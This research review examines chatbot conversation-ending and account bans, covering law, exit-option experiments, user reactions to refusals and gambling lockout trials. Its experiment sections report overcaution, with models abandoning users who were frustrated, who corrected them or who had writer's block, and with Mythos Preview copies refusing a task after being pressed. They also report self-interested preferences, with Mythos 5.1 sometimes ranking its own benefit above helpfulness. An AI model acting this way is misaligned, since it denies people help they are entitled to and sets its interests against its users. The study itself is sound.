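The company has also changed the grounds it gives for bans. Its reports on 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only violations of the usage policy, but later reports add violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. If the company began counting more kinds of bans as well, the earlier and later figures are not fully comparable.

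Anthropic also does not break the bans down by reason, so it is unknown how many involved threats, spam or an unsupported country. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation reports. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of the total.

### Other companies' rules

OpenAI has said it may pause a user's account after ending several of their conversations over violence. Anthropic has announced no similar rule for Claude, so Claude could end a conversation with Owen every night without him being locked out, unless Anthropic separately acted against his account.

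At Google and Microsoft, a ban can reach beyond the chatbot. Google's May 2024 terms of service let it suspend access to its services or delete a user's whole Google account for serious or repeated breaches. Microsoft's services agreement lets it close a Microsoft account. Owen could therefore lose his email while he needs it to apply for jobs. Google promises advance notice, a reason and a chance to respond where reasonably possible, except in cases such as harm to other people. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, can also suspend or terminate access under its terms.

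Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced softer measures in late 2024, including a notice after an hour-long session and a pop-up that refers people who mention self-harm to a crisis line. A year later the company closed open-ended chat to minors.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

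The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. General assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT could fit the definition, since some people use them for company. Anthropic's transparency page links to a protocol on suicide and self-harm.

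New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. During a continuing conversation, operators must remind users of any age at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Both states require forms of redirection, but neither law specifies when a company should end a conversation or close an account, or gives a banned user a right to appeal.

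The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how companies shut users out. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must give a user specific reasons when it suspends or closes their account because their content was illegal or broke its terms. Article 20 requires online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, to accept complaints about such decisions for at least six months. Platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide those complaints. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rule.

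These rules fit a social network better than a chatbot. A post on a social network reaches the public, but Owen's messages about his manager go only to the chatbot, so Article 20 probably wouldn't cover a ban based on them. Article 17 might, if his saved chat history counts as information stored at his request, but the law on that is unsettled. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai and reports separately on those. Its overview doesn't list them, but it describes blocking illegal web addresses through Anthropic's search provider, which suggests web search is one of them.

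## Tests of language models that are given a way to leave

Outsiders cannot see how often Claude ends real conversations, but they can give a language model a way to leave and count how often it does. The user in these tests is an old transcript, a fixed script or another model playing a part. The tests can show when a model would leave and whether a small change in the set-up alters that, but not whether leaving helps the person, because no real person is there to go to bed or call a relative afterwards.

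### Three ways out

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave a conversation. A model could call a function provided as a tool, write the set phrase SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time, or answer a "well-being check" that the researchers inserted after each reply. The check asked the model to pick one symbol to continue or another to move to a new conversation. The researchers then removed the exchange so that it could not affect later replies.

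The researchers told the models that leaving would not stop the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, did not always account for this. In one case it called the tool for leaving 13 times before writing the story the user had asked for.

The conversations came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real chats with OpenAI's models. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered every user message in each conversation. The researchers counted a conversation as an exit if the model left at any point. Exit rates ran from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the collection and the method of leaving.

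Ensign and colleagues thought these rates were too high, partly because the models sometimes misread the direct question. Some users had asked for a translation of whatever they typed, and the model treated the question as more text to translate. Others had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, and the model mistook the question for the document. Such errors made up 1,852 (22%) of Qwen's 8,319 exits on WildChat.

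The models were also reading conversations in which another model had written the earlier replies. In a separate test, this raised exit rates by up to four times, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Allowing for both problems, they estimated that the real rates were between 0.06% and 7%. They seem to have corrected for the largest inflation they measured, so the range is better read as a low estimate.

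### How the wording changes the rate

To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues built a set of 1,630 single messages covering 163 kinds of situation. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight ones. These figures do not predict exit rates in everyday use, because 1,460 of the messages were harmful requests.

The researchers then reworded the option, replacing "switch to a new interaction" with phrases such as "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user". They had expected the mention of ending to make models leave less often, but some left more often. The new wording mostly changed how often a model left, not which kinds of conversation it left. Asking a model directly instead of offering it the tool, however, often changed which conversations it left.

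Even the order of the choices could matter. One small model, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, left 59% of the time on a set of harmless messages when the question listed leaving first, and 11% when it listed continuing first. Ensign and colleagues pointed out that people's stated preferences also shift with the wording of a question, so instability alone does not show that a model has no preferences. But because the exit rate depends partly on how the instructions are written, a company deciding whether to let a model leave has to test the exact version it plans to release.

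### Leaving without refusing

Many exits followed harmful requests or abuse, but models also left when a user asked them to play a role, described something disgusting or wrote in capitals. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, saying it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. It also left some users who raised mental health concerns or complained of writer's block, citing its difficulty with emotional topics. Ensign and colleagues called such cases "overbail", which would be the worst kind of error for someone like Nadia.

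Models sometimes left without having refused anything, so leaving was not simply a stronger form of refusing. This happened in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and the way out. When the researchers tested versions of one model that others had altered to refuse less, this rate rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only with some ways out.

The 13% figure is approximate. A model that calls the tool may write nothing else, so the researchers could not check whether it would also have refused. Instead, they multiplied the chance that it left by the chance that it did not refuse when it had no way to leave. If a model refused a message half the time and left half the time, this method would report 25% even if it left only when it would have refused.

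Models could also refuse a request and stay in the conversation. The clearest examples involved immediate danger to other people, such as a user who claimed to have planted a bomb and wanted help hiding the evidence. The researchers explained that a model that stays may still talk the user out of harming anyone. Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk fits this reasoning.

Ensign and colleagues suggested making exits less absolute, such as with a short pause that grows longer if the behaviour continues. Auren, a subscription app built on Claude, already lets the model lock a user out for a period the model chooses, or ban them permanently.

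### The tests behind Claude's feature

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran three kinds of test and reported the results in the model's system card. In one, it repeatedly offered Claude two tasks and told it to do whichever it preferred. Some of the tasks were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing". Anthropic converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and treated the average rating of the opt-out tasks as neutral. The ratings of 87.2% of the harmful tasks were below that average, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact.

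So Claude would usually rather do nothing than do harm. But training alone could produce that pattern, which makes the result better evidence of how Claude would use an exit than of whether it needs one for its own sake.

Anthropic also used an automated tool to screen 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of the model. It found signs of distress in 1,382 of them, or 0.55%, and signs of great happiness in slightly more. The most common cause of apparent distress was repeated requests for harmful, unethical or graphic content. Another was Claude's failure at a technical task, often as the user grew frustrated. An exit triggered by apparent distress alone would therefore cut off some people who had done nothing wrong and still needed technical help.

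In the third test, another copy of Claude played 850 invented users, with troubling users overrepresented, and Claude could end the conversation at any time. It most often ended conversations involving harmful content, privacy violations or sexual material, and rarely ended those about coding or legal advice. In a sample conversation, the user opened by insulting Claude over an answer it had never given. Claude asked what the question had been, received more insults and left in its second reply. Claude is meant to be more patient when using the released feature.

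### What newer models say about leaving

In April 2026, Anthropic reported interviews with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was consistently negative about dealing with abusive users. Researchers gave it internal documents for three longer interviews, in which one of its main concerns was that it could not end conversations in Claude Code. Claude Code has since gained that feature.

Several people at Anthropic reported that some copies of Mythos Preview had declared a task too difficult, said they did not wish to continue, and kept refusing when pressed. Anthropic's automated monitoring of the model's apparent emotions had missed these cases, which an exit tool would at least have made easy to count.

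Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, found that Mythos 5.1 also wished to be able to end abusive interactions. The model described this as a minimal form of control over its situation, not as relief from distress. Researchers then made it choose between measures for its own benefit, including the ability to end conversations, and being more helpful to users. It chose its own benefit 25% of the time. In most of those cases, it argued that users would benefit too. Without those answers, the figure was 13%. It almost never chose its own benefit when doing so would cause people more than trivial harm.

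These answers have the weakness that Suleyman identified in Claude's statements about its moral status. In 93.9% of its interview responses, the model itself said that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Still, researchers can check the answers against its behaviour, because a model that says it wants an exit but ranks it below helping people should use one sparingly.

### Do models leave at the right moment?

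Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an exit tool with instructions paraphrased from Anthropic's rules, including the exception for people at risk. Scripted users sent five to eight messages each and did not back down, whatever Claude replied.

| Kind of conversation | Ended by Claude |
|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Repeated harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
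| Pointless repetition | 2 of 8 |
| Ordinary frustration | 2 of 12 |
| Insults | 0 of 16 |
| Claims of authority over Claude | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependence | 0 of 12 |
| Distress or crisis | 0 of 8 |

Claude stayed in all eight conversations with users in crisis, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If it left one in ten such conversations, it would still have a 43% chance of staying in all eight. Claude had also been instructed to stay, so the result does not show what it would do without that instruction.

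The two exits over ordinary frustration are concerning because frustrated users far outnumber dangerous ones. Some of the exits over harmful requests are also questionable. One scripted user, who claimed to be a journalist investigating online radicalisation, kept asking for recruiters' exact words until Claude ended the conversation at the fifth message. Claude could not tell whether he was really a journalist, just as it could not be sure about the novelist.

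The more serious failures were in conversations that Claude did not end. In two of the runs with repeated harmful requests, it supplied information it should have withheld and never used the tool. This weakens the case for relying on Claude to leave when it fails to refuse. If it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, it has no reason to refuse or to leave. A separate detector might still catch the mistake and end the conversation.

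Having the tool did not make Claude firmer in the conversations it stayed in. Its replies to insulting users became slightly more appeasing, by 0.47 points on a five-point scale, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.92. The same model also scored the replies, so the size of this effect is doubtful.

### Insults and announced exits

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested whether eight models would abandon a harmless task, such as fixing code, when the user became abusive. Each scripted user began politely and grew more hostile over five messages, in English or Chinese. The models had no exit tool, so the researchers looked for replies that announced an unconditional end. They separately counted replies that withdrew without ruling out further help, and replies that did some work on a task. The table gives the results for the fifth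 message, from 48 conversations per model.

| Model | Announced an end | Stepped back | Did some work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% |

The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI, suggests that a test of one model is a poor guide to how its successor will behave. A model that rarely exits may still fail to help the user. Claude Fable 5 always said it remained available, but it did some work in only 7 of its 48 replies. The figures for stepping back are less certain than those for announced endings, because human coders agreed less closely with the automated labels for stepping back.

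A model that only announces the end of a conversation can also go on to continue it. In four conversations, a model announced the end after the fourth message. The researchers sent the fifth anyway, and in three of these conversations the model's next reply no longer announced an end. A working exit tool would have made the first decision final, whether or not it was right.

### Longer conversations

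In the study by Guey and colleagues, no model announced an end during the first three messages. Four of 384 replies did so at the fourth message and 62 at the fifth. But the insults grew worse with each message, so the models may have been reacting to the latest insult rather than to the length of the exchange. In a smaller comparison where users stayed frustrated without becoming insulting, a model announced an end in only one of 64 conversations.

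Some evidence suggests that a conversation's length matters in itself. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 seemed to move from ordinary refusals to apparent distress after repeated requests. Anthropic later found that Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to amplify negative emotion from one reply to the next, while newer models mostly did not. A newer model might therefore be less likely to leave just because a conversation is long.

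A long conversation could also make a model stay when it should leave. Ensign and colleagues warned that some models may forget an exit option that appears only in the instructions at the start. Apart from the WildChat and ShareGPT tests, their experiments used at most two or three user messages, and Mehta's longest scripts had eight. Nadia's conversations about number plates ran for a week. A better test would end short and very long conversations with the same message and compare how often the model leaves.

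## Experiments on how people react to refusals, redirection and being cut off

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which a chatbot ended its conversations with randomly chosen participants. They have mostly studied refusals instead, by asking people to rate a reply or checking what real users typed next. People don't get what they asked for in either case, but after a refusal they can keep typing.

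### Which refusals people mind least

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared four ways an AI can withhold an answer. In a flat refusal, the AI only said no, and in an explained refusal, it also gave a reason. In redirection, it declined but offered safer, related information. In partial help, it discussed the subject in general terms, left out anything the user could act on, and didn't mention that it was leaving something out.

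The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked each of four mock chatbots two questions and rated every reply, producing 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but the researchers gave participants a harmless or harmful motive for asking each one. A participant asking how to check someone's academic achievements, for example, might play an employer vetting an applicant or someone seeking the records without consent. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives but not those with harmful ones. For the others, they did the reverse.

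The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Partial help | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

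Participants disliked a refusal somewhat less when it came with a reason or an alternative, and they rated partial help much higher than either. But partial help was the only approach that hid the refusal, and participants rated it at least as transparent as an explained refusal. People can't object to an omission they haven't noticed, so a company that wants to be honest with its users shouldn't choose a refusal style based on these ratings alone.

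In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a flat refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by about 3.5 points among people with a harmless motive and 2.5 points among people with a harmful one. The researchers concluded the opposite, that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to being refused, but their regression cannot support that. The motive and the type of reply together determined whether the chatbot had treated the person correctly, so the regression could not separate the effects of these three factors. Adding its terms back together does recover the average for each group, and the figures above come from those averages.

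That fits the common expectation that the novelist, who has done nothing wrong, would resent a refusal more than Owen would. But it is weak evidence about real users because the participants were playing parts, the researchers could not check whether they stayed in role, and each exchange stopped after one reply.

### One refusal or several

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people tire of refusals. The researchers showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI replies. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false.

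On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. Giving a reason raised it to 1.9 when the system refused twice, but only to 1.4 when it refused four times, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a system was right to refuse.

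At the end, participants rated the system overall, including how much they trusted it and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups did not differ significantly. The large drop that Zheng and colleagues measured straight after a refusal may therefore partly reflect brief annoyance. Refusals had a more lasting effect on people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

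However, these refusals cited only missing or conflicting information, which gives users no reason to feel accused. A safety refusal can imply that the user is dangerous, and closing the conversation would make that implication clearer.

### What users do after a refusal

People often stop after a refusal, but many of them would have stopped anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in how language models write to separate the refusal's effect from the stopping that would have happened without it. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so comparing what the users did next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect, provided that nothing else about the conversations explains the difference.

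Kireyev applied this method to requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, in two public collections of real chats. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The largest effect was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kireyev's figures imply that about 17% of users sent another message after a refusal, compared with about 34% who would have after an answer. The estimate of this drop is rough, with an uncertainty range of 6.5 to 28 percentage points. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, the drop was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. The effect can therefore differ for the same model depending on who is using it.

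A simple comparison would have exaggerated some of these effects, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. For Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

Kireyev also had a language model classify what users wrote when they did continue. The table leaves out blank messages.

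| User's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to manipulate or pressure the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, farewell or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Something else | 1.5% | 0.8% |

About 78% of the people who wrote again after a refusal were still pursuing the request, and only one in ten moved on to something else. This partly supports the argument that people will keep trying if a system only refuses. But they may try again without bad intent. The novelist, for example, might rephrase her request to explain that the stalker is a character in her book, and ending the conversation then would prevent her from giving the explanation the system needed.

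Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but refusals are rare, so they account for only a small share of complaints. In the same two collections, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals were about 2.5% of replies in one and under 1% in the other, and that users mostly gave feedback on poor answers.

The logs do not show what the silent users did next. Owen might have given up, opened a new chat or taken the same request to another company, and Kireyev's data would look the same in each case. The people in these collections were also more likely than most to be enthusiasts or testers, and the models date from 2023 to 2025.

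### Replies to abusive users

Abuse of chatbots was common well before the current models. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reported earlier estimates that between 10% and more than 40% of people's remarks to artificial agents were abusive. In one supervised trial in educational settings, nearly 40% of students abused the agent. Robots' pleas for sympathy generally failed to move people.

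In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) followed up their collection of assistants' replies to harassment by asking online workers which replies were appropriate. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while ratings of some other replies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. But the raters were bystanders, and a reply they consider appropriate may not calm the person who sent the insult.

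Experiments can measure how abusers react. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that Chin and colleagues (2020) found an agent's conversational style could affect users' emotions. That is some reason to think a calmer reply could help, though a change in how someone feels might not change what they type next.

Newer research has mostly examined how the models behave. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) studied dialogues that users of companion chatbots had shared online, and found that the chatbots went along with about 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassment. Guey and colleagues used scripted users to insult eight recent models, and found that the models announced they were ending the conversation about as often in Chinese as in English. Neither result shows whether a real person calms down, apologises or gets angrier when a chatbot withdraws.

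Ensign and colleagues noted that Bing users complained that the chatbot ended conversations too often. This is limited evidence of how people react to an actual ending, because complaints alone can't show how many users minded or whether anyone behaved better in the next conversation.

### Refusals met in distress

For someone like Nadia, a refusal may mean losing the only company available that night. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

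Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, but the researchers did not count how many felt rejected and how many felt helped. They asked all participants to rate the effects of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was close to the midpoint for both users (3.64) and professionals (4.07), though individual ratings varied widely. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49).

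These averages probably make refusals look worse than they are, because most of the examples came from news reports and online posts about bad experiences. The long-term ratings are also guesses about what would happen to somebody else.

At least five of the six users interviewed described feeling hurt, angry, insulted or unsupported. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, said he felt as if he were losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another user came to accept that the response was meant to be safe, yet "still felt like nobody could help me". A third went to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused, a small example of displacement.

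One woman preferred an open refusal to a gentle change of subject. She said that soft refusals were kinder to newcomers, but that regular users learned to recognise the stock phrases and then found it harder to tell what the chatbot was doing. Her account is a reason to doubt that the partial help in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues would stay popular. Their participants saw it only once, whereas someone who talks to the same chatbot every night would have many chances to recognise it.

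Scripted referrals also caused problems. The same woman worried that calling 988 could bring the police to her door. Another user felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, since he already knew he could. Professionals generally supported referrals because they considered a chatbot's other replies too unpredictable in a crisis. But one acknowledged that a bare crisis number could feel to users as though "the AI is hanging up on them".

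Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected 53 first-person accounts of turning to a chatbot in crisis and found that many people did so because they lacked access to professionals or feared burdening others. Telling them to contact a professional or a friend does not remove these barriers. The 16 experts the researchers interviewed still considered human connection essential, and the researchers suggested that a chatbot should help the person prepare to seek it. Nadia's chatbot, for instance, might help her write a message to her sister instead of only displaying a phone number.

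### Crisis referrals, breaks and time limits

Researchers have measured how often chatbots refer people to crisis services much more closely than whether people follow the advice. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that general chatbots gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of simulated crises when users expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 5.4% for companion apps. The figure for general chatbots rose to 96.7% when users described a plan. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) classified whether chatbots still point to outside help after the user has declined it, and how urgently they do so.

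Those tests can identify a chatbot that fails to offer help, but they can't show whether referrals work, because a simulated user cannot ring a crisis line. No published trial appears to have compared real users who received a chatbot's crisis referral with similar users who did not. Withholding referrals from people in danger would be unethical, but researchers could compare giving only a phone number with offering to help make the call.

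There also appears to be no published trial of break reminders or session limits in chatbots, although companies already use both and two American states require regular reminders. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They randomised the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, but not how long people could talk. Adding a group with a nightly limit to a similar trial would test whether limits help.

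De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied users who were already trying to leave. People said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was over half. In the researchers' experiments, emotionally manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people talking for longer, as Kireyev noted. Some long sessions might therefore end sooner, without a limit, if the chatbot simply said goodbye back.

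### From refusals to closed conversations

The refusal experiments support a few cautious guesses about ending conversations. A short explanation would probably make an ending less annoying, at least if endings are rare. People who have done nothing wrong would probably resent being cut off more than people who have. Many of the people who would have kept pressing a refused request would have to open a new chat to do so.

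It is unknown how many users would try to continue after a chat is closed, and some might treat the closure as a challenge. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users who believed the loss of an AI companion was reversible kept trying to fix it, so an ending that is easy to undo could encourage some people to persist.

In the earlier comparison between ending a conversation and redirecting it, ratings of refusals mainly help estimate how much a person loses when wrongly cut off. They do not measure how many people carry on elsewhere or how much worse off an at-risk person becomes, and either of those can change which option is better.

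A company could find out much of this with a trial on conversations that its system would normally end. The company would end a random half of them, redirect the other half, and count how many users returned to the same subject within a week. Counting returns is practical, since *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) did so in a field experiment on a working AI platform, where a more personal style of chatbot increased the number of sessions by about 7%.

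If 50% of the redirected users came back to the subject, the company would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. It would have to exclude anyone who might be at imminent risk, so the trial could not settle the cases where abandonment matters most. It would also need to ask participants about other chatbots, because Owen would appear as a success in the company's own records if he took his plans to a competitor.

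## Randomised trials of short lockouts and softer measures in gambling

Gambling researchers have locked out people chosen at random and compared them with people who kept their access, which chatbot researchers apparently have not done. Random assignment deals with selection bias, since both groups should contain similar numbers of people who had already decided to cut down. Only one small trial has tested a lockout lasting days. Much larger experiments have tested phone calls and enforced breaks, which leave the account open.

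### A week without one gambling site

French law lets online gamblers block themselves from a site for at least seven days, and they cannot shorten the block. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of At-Risk Gamblers' Temporary Self-Exclusion from Internet Gambling Sites*, tested this on 60 people with moderate gambling problems. All had scored between 3 and 7 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a questionnaire on which 8 or more indicates severe problems. An interviewer helped 30 people block their favourite site, and the other 30 gambled as usual. The researchers checked everyone's gambling accounts and interviewed them after 15 days and after two months.

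After 15 days, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The table gives the average changes after two months. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the block had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Blocked group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bet per day (euros) | −13.9 | −8.1 | 0.073 |
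| Time spent gambling (minutes) | −26.7 | −10.3 | 0.269 |
| Illusion of control over the game | −1.1 | +1.0 | 0.048 |
| Sense of being unable to stop | −2.7 | +0.2 | 0.039 |
| Desire to gamble | −0.3 | +1.1 | 0.049 |
| PGSI score | −2.3 | −2.4 | 0.830 |

The block therefore had no clear effect on money, time or gambling problems. It may have changed how people thought about gambling, since someone who goes a week without it could learn that they can stop. But the three significant results were only just significant, and the researchers compared the groups on 11 measures at two months without correcting for the number of comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.005, and none of the three results had a p-value that low.

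The control group also cut its betting, by €8 a day, perhaps because its members knew that researchers were watching their accounts. Without that group, researchers might have attributed the blocked group's entire fall of €14 a day to the block.

Most of the blocked gamblers described the week as a good experience, but 10% thought they had gambled more since it ended. Nobody gambled on another site during the week or extended the block when it ran out.

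### What the French trial could have missed

With 30 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another). It would miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation about three times in four. In the published plan, *Online gambling's moderators* (2015), the researchers explained that they had no earlier results from which to calculate a sample size.

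The blocked group's betting fell by about €6 a day more than the control group's. The range implied by the p-value runs from an extra fall of about €12 a day to no difference, so the effect on money is better read as uncertain than as zero.

The trial also measured gambling over each person's last seven active days, meaning days on which they gambled at least once, and this could hide an improvement. Someone who used to bet €20 on three days a week and now bets €20 on one day would appear unchanged. Participants gambled about three times a week on average, so at the 15-day check, many people's seven days would have included some from before the block.

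Blocking one site for a week is a weak test of exclusion. Most participants used only one gambling site, but two-thirds also gambled offline, where the block did not apply. The block was also far shorter than the exclusions of several months or more that many gamblers choose, and account records suggest that people are much less likely to return after these longer exclusions.

Most participants did not think they had a problem, which may explain why they waited out the week without looking for another site. Someone who gambles compulsively might look for one. As one participant said of the block, "when you really want to gamble, you do not use this".

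The trial does resemble a chatbot lockout in that its participants had not sought a block, though they had agreed to take part in a study. It is therefore better evidence about people like Owen, who did not ask to be locked out until Thursday, than most research on self-exclusion is.

### A phone call, a letter or nothing

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, phones some of the customers who lose the most. In *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) tested these calls on customers from the top 0.5% by losses, who had lost an average of 88,197 kroner (roughly $10,000) in a year. The researchers formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex and similar age and losses. They randomly assigned one person in each group to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact.

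*Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2020), a further analysis of the trial, describes the calls. The caller explained that the customer was among those who had lost the most, asked them to guess their losses, and offered to tell them the real figure. Callers had trained in motivational interviewing, which helps people voice their own reasons for changing, and could also help the customer set a limit or take a break from gambling. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter included as much of the same content as possible.

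The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount bet multiplied by the share that the company keeps on average. A customer who bets 1,000 kroner on a game that pays back 90% has a theoretical loss of 100 kroner, even if they win. This measure tracks how much people gamble and is less affected by luck than their actual losses are. The 12-week figures below come from *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, which summarises the trial's earlier results.

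| Group | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | 3% | 7% |

An effect that lasts a year is impressive for a six-minute conversation. More than 93% of the customers were still with the company at the end of that year, so the result does not depend on many people closing their accounts.

However, the one-year percentages cover only the 596 trios in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff reached 633 of the 1,003 people they were meant to phone, and people who answer may differ from people who don't. When the researchers counted everyone assigned to a call, including those who never answered, the phone group still did better than the group with no contact, but the average effect must have been smaller. If the people staff never reached cut back by 7%, like the control group, the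 average fall for everyone assigned to a call would be about 21%. The clear advantage of the call over the letter appeared only in the trios where both got through.

The records also covered only Norsk Tipping, which had almost 80% of Norway's regulated gambling market. But a customer embarrassed by the call could have moved some of their betting to another company, and that would have counted as a success in the trial.

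A Swedish study provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, compared 1,420 customers who completed a similar call with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. Over the next four weeks, 10% of those who took the call set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of the others, and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 8%. Abstinence from gambling did not differ significantly. The groups were not randomised, and the researchers left out 241 people who answered but didn't want to talk. The unreached group probably included people who would also have refused, so the comparison favours the call.

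### Messages and prompts to set limits

Automatic messages cost much less than calls. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) studied 17,452 randomly selected Norsk Tipping customers. They tested messages with different combinations of figures on the person's own gambling, a comparison with other players, and a recommendation. Later papers cite the study as evidence that personalised messages can reduce spending.

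Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies and found some support for telling people how their gambling compares with that of others. In two studies of college students, those who received this information later reported gambling less than those who did not. The evidence on generic pop-up warnings was mixed, and in one study some warnings were followed by more gambling.

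Few people act on prompts to set a spending limit. Riley and colleagues describe a study by Heirene and Gainsbury, who messaged customers of Australian betting sites. Of those who received a message, 0.71% set a deposit limit, compared with 0.08% of those who did not. That is a ninefold increase, but only one extra limit for about every 160 people messaged. People who set limits then gambled less, though they may have been planning to cut down anyway. In a trial by Ivanova and colleagues, prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce gambling. A company that counts how many users switch on a safety feature could therefore report success even when users' behaviour has not changed.

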